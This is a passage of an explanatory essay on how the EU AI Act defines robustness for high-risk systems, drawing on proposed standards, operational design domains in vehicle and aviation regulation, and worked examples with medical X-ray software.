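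The 2026 amendment also gave providers more time to comply. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, expected the duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the law, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. An X-ray model sold as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I.

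### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that general standards alone are not enough. They separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbances the system must withstand. They draw on Freiesleben and Grote's definition but want to connect it to practical tests. They don't give tolerance its own heading, but they say it depends on the risks of the system's use.

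Three "contextual drivers" help a provider work out which disturbances matter. The first is the use case, which covers the task and its setting. For example, a scanner model for one hospital department may have to handle different radiation doses. The second is the data, since images can have blur and noise, while text can have typing errors and changes of style. The third is the model, because different architectures and training settings are sensitive to different changes.

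Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of similar disease-detecting networks to show how much the tests can vary. One study tested a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays from the NIH. Both measured AUC before and after the change in images. Although the task, the type of network and the metric are much the same, the first study's result would be little evidence of how a network handles images from a new source, and the second's would be little evidence of how it handles adversarial attacks.

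Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would fix shared principles and terms, and standards for each field, such as healthcare, that would list the relevant disturbances and link them to stages of development. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and supervised test environments, and providers could propose new methods. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this fits the Commission's request, which asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can assess in light of their system's purpose.

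A list of disturbances would narrow the choice of tests but would not set a pass mark. Two providers could both test their X-ray models on new scanners, as a healthcare standard might recommend, yet one could allow performance to drop by 3 points and the other by 15. Tamponi and colleagues also want guidance on thresholds, but the contributions from providers would be only informative, not binding. Unless the healthcare standard sets a limit or a way to calculate one, the provider still decides how large a drop to accept.

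### Fields that state the domain in advance

Before they test an automated vehicle, engineers state the conditions in which its driving system is specifically designed to function. The standards body SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD) in its J3016 taxonomy. They include limits on the environment, the place and the time of day.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, provides a concrete specification. In its original version, which took effect in 2021, the system may drive at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. One acceptance criterion concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. If v is the difference in speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

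v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². Losing a speed difference of v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing by v gives a time to collision. The second term allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the other car is slower by 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Hitting the other car is then a failure if it cuts in 15 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 5 metres ahead. The rule assumes that the other car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

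Under the robustness definition, the robustness target is the absence of a collision, the modifier is the way the other car cuts in, and the tolerance is zero. The ODD and the formula together determine the modifier domain. The ODD alone would not be enough, because it includes cut-ins that no car could avoid and does not define success.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the same idea to machine learning in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It asks applicants to describe the machine-learning component's operational design domain (ODD) using operating parameters. For a camera that helps pilots find a runway, these might include distance, visibility and angle of approach. Applicants should show that their data cover this domain, and the system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside it. The agency sets no general accuracy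 figure, because the required performance depends on a safety assessment of each application.

A modifier domain limits only what a robustness claim covers, whereas an ODD also limits the use of the system. For example, an automated lane-keeping system must ask the driver to take over as the car approaches the end of the motorway. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a stop, normally starting at least ten seconds after the request.

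This works only if the system can detect that it is leaving the domain. Software for reading X-rays could check the scanner model in the image file and refuse images from any scanner not on its list. But it could not tell from the images that a hospital's doctors use a different definition of pneumonia. People have to check for that kind of change before they install the software.

A handover can also change which system we are judging. Both Article 15, which allows backup and fail-safe plans, and the ISO/IEC draft, which allows organisational measures, accept that a system may be robust because a person takes over. Suppose the X-ray software at the third hospital passes a random 80% of images to radiologists who are right 88% of the time, and is still right on only 61% of the rest. The combined accuracy is

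0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 61% = 82.6%.

The hospital might find 82.6% accuracy acceptable, but the model has not become any better at reading the hospital's images. If the software handed over every image, the combined accuracy would be 88%, and the hospital would have no reason to buy it. A claim about such a system should therefore include how often it hands images over.

### What general wording gains and costs

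The AI Act covers university admissions, credit checks and medical devices, so no single metric or acceptable drop in performance could suit all of them. Parliament would also struggle to keep technical figures current, and Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Legislators could not borrow an agreed scientific definition either, because there was none; *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) surveyed hundreds of papers and found the notion ill-defined. General wording also lets the law cover uses that legislators did not foresee.

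The drawback is that providers largely choose their own test. If two companies sell identical copies of the X-ray model, each with a tolerance of 10 points, one could test it only at the second hospital, where it loses 7 points, and report that it is robust. The other could also test it at the third hospital, find a loss of 31 points, and have to improve the model or restrict its use. The more careful company would be worse off, although both copies posed the same risk to patients at the third hospital.

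Requiring providers to document and justify their choices helps because an assessor can then ask why the first company left out the third hospital, but the assessor also needs grounds for rejecting the answer. The lane-keeping regulation provides them because it covers one function on one type of road. Similarly, a standard for chest X-ray software could require a minimum accuracy at each of several hospitals that supplied no training data, while the Act itself stayed general. Someone would have to write such a standard for every important use, and the European committees missed their April 2025 deadline even for the general standards.
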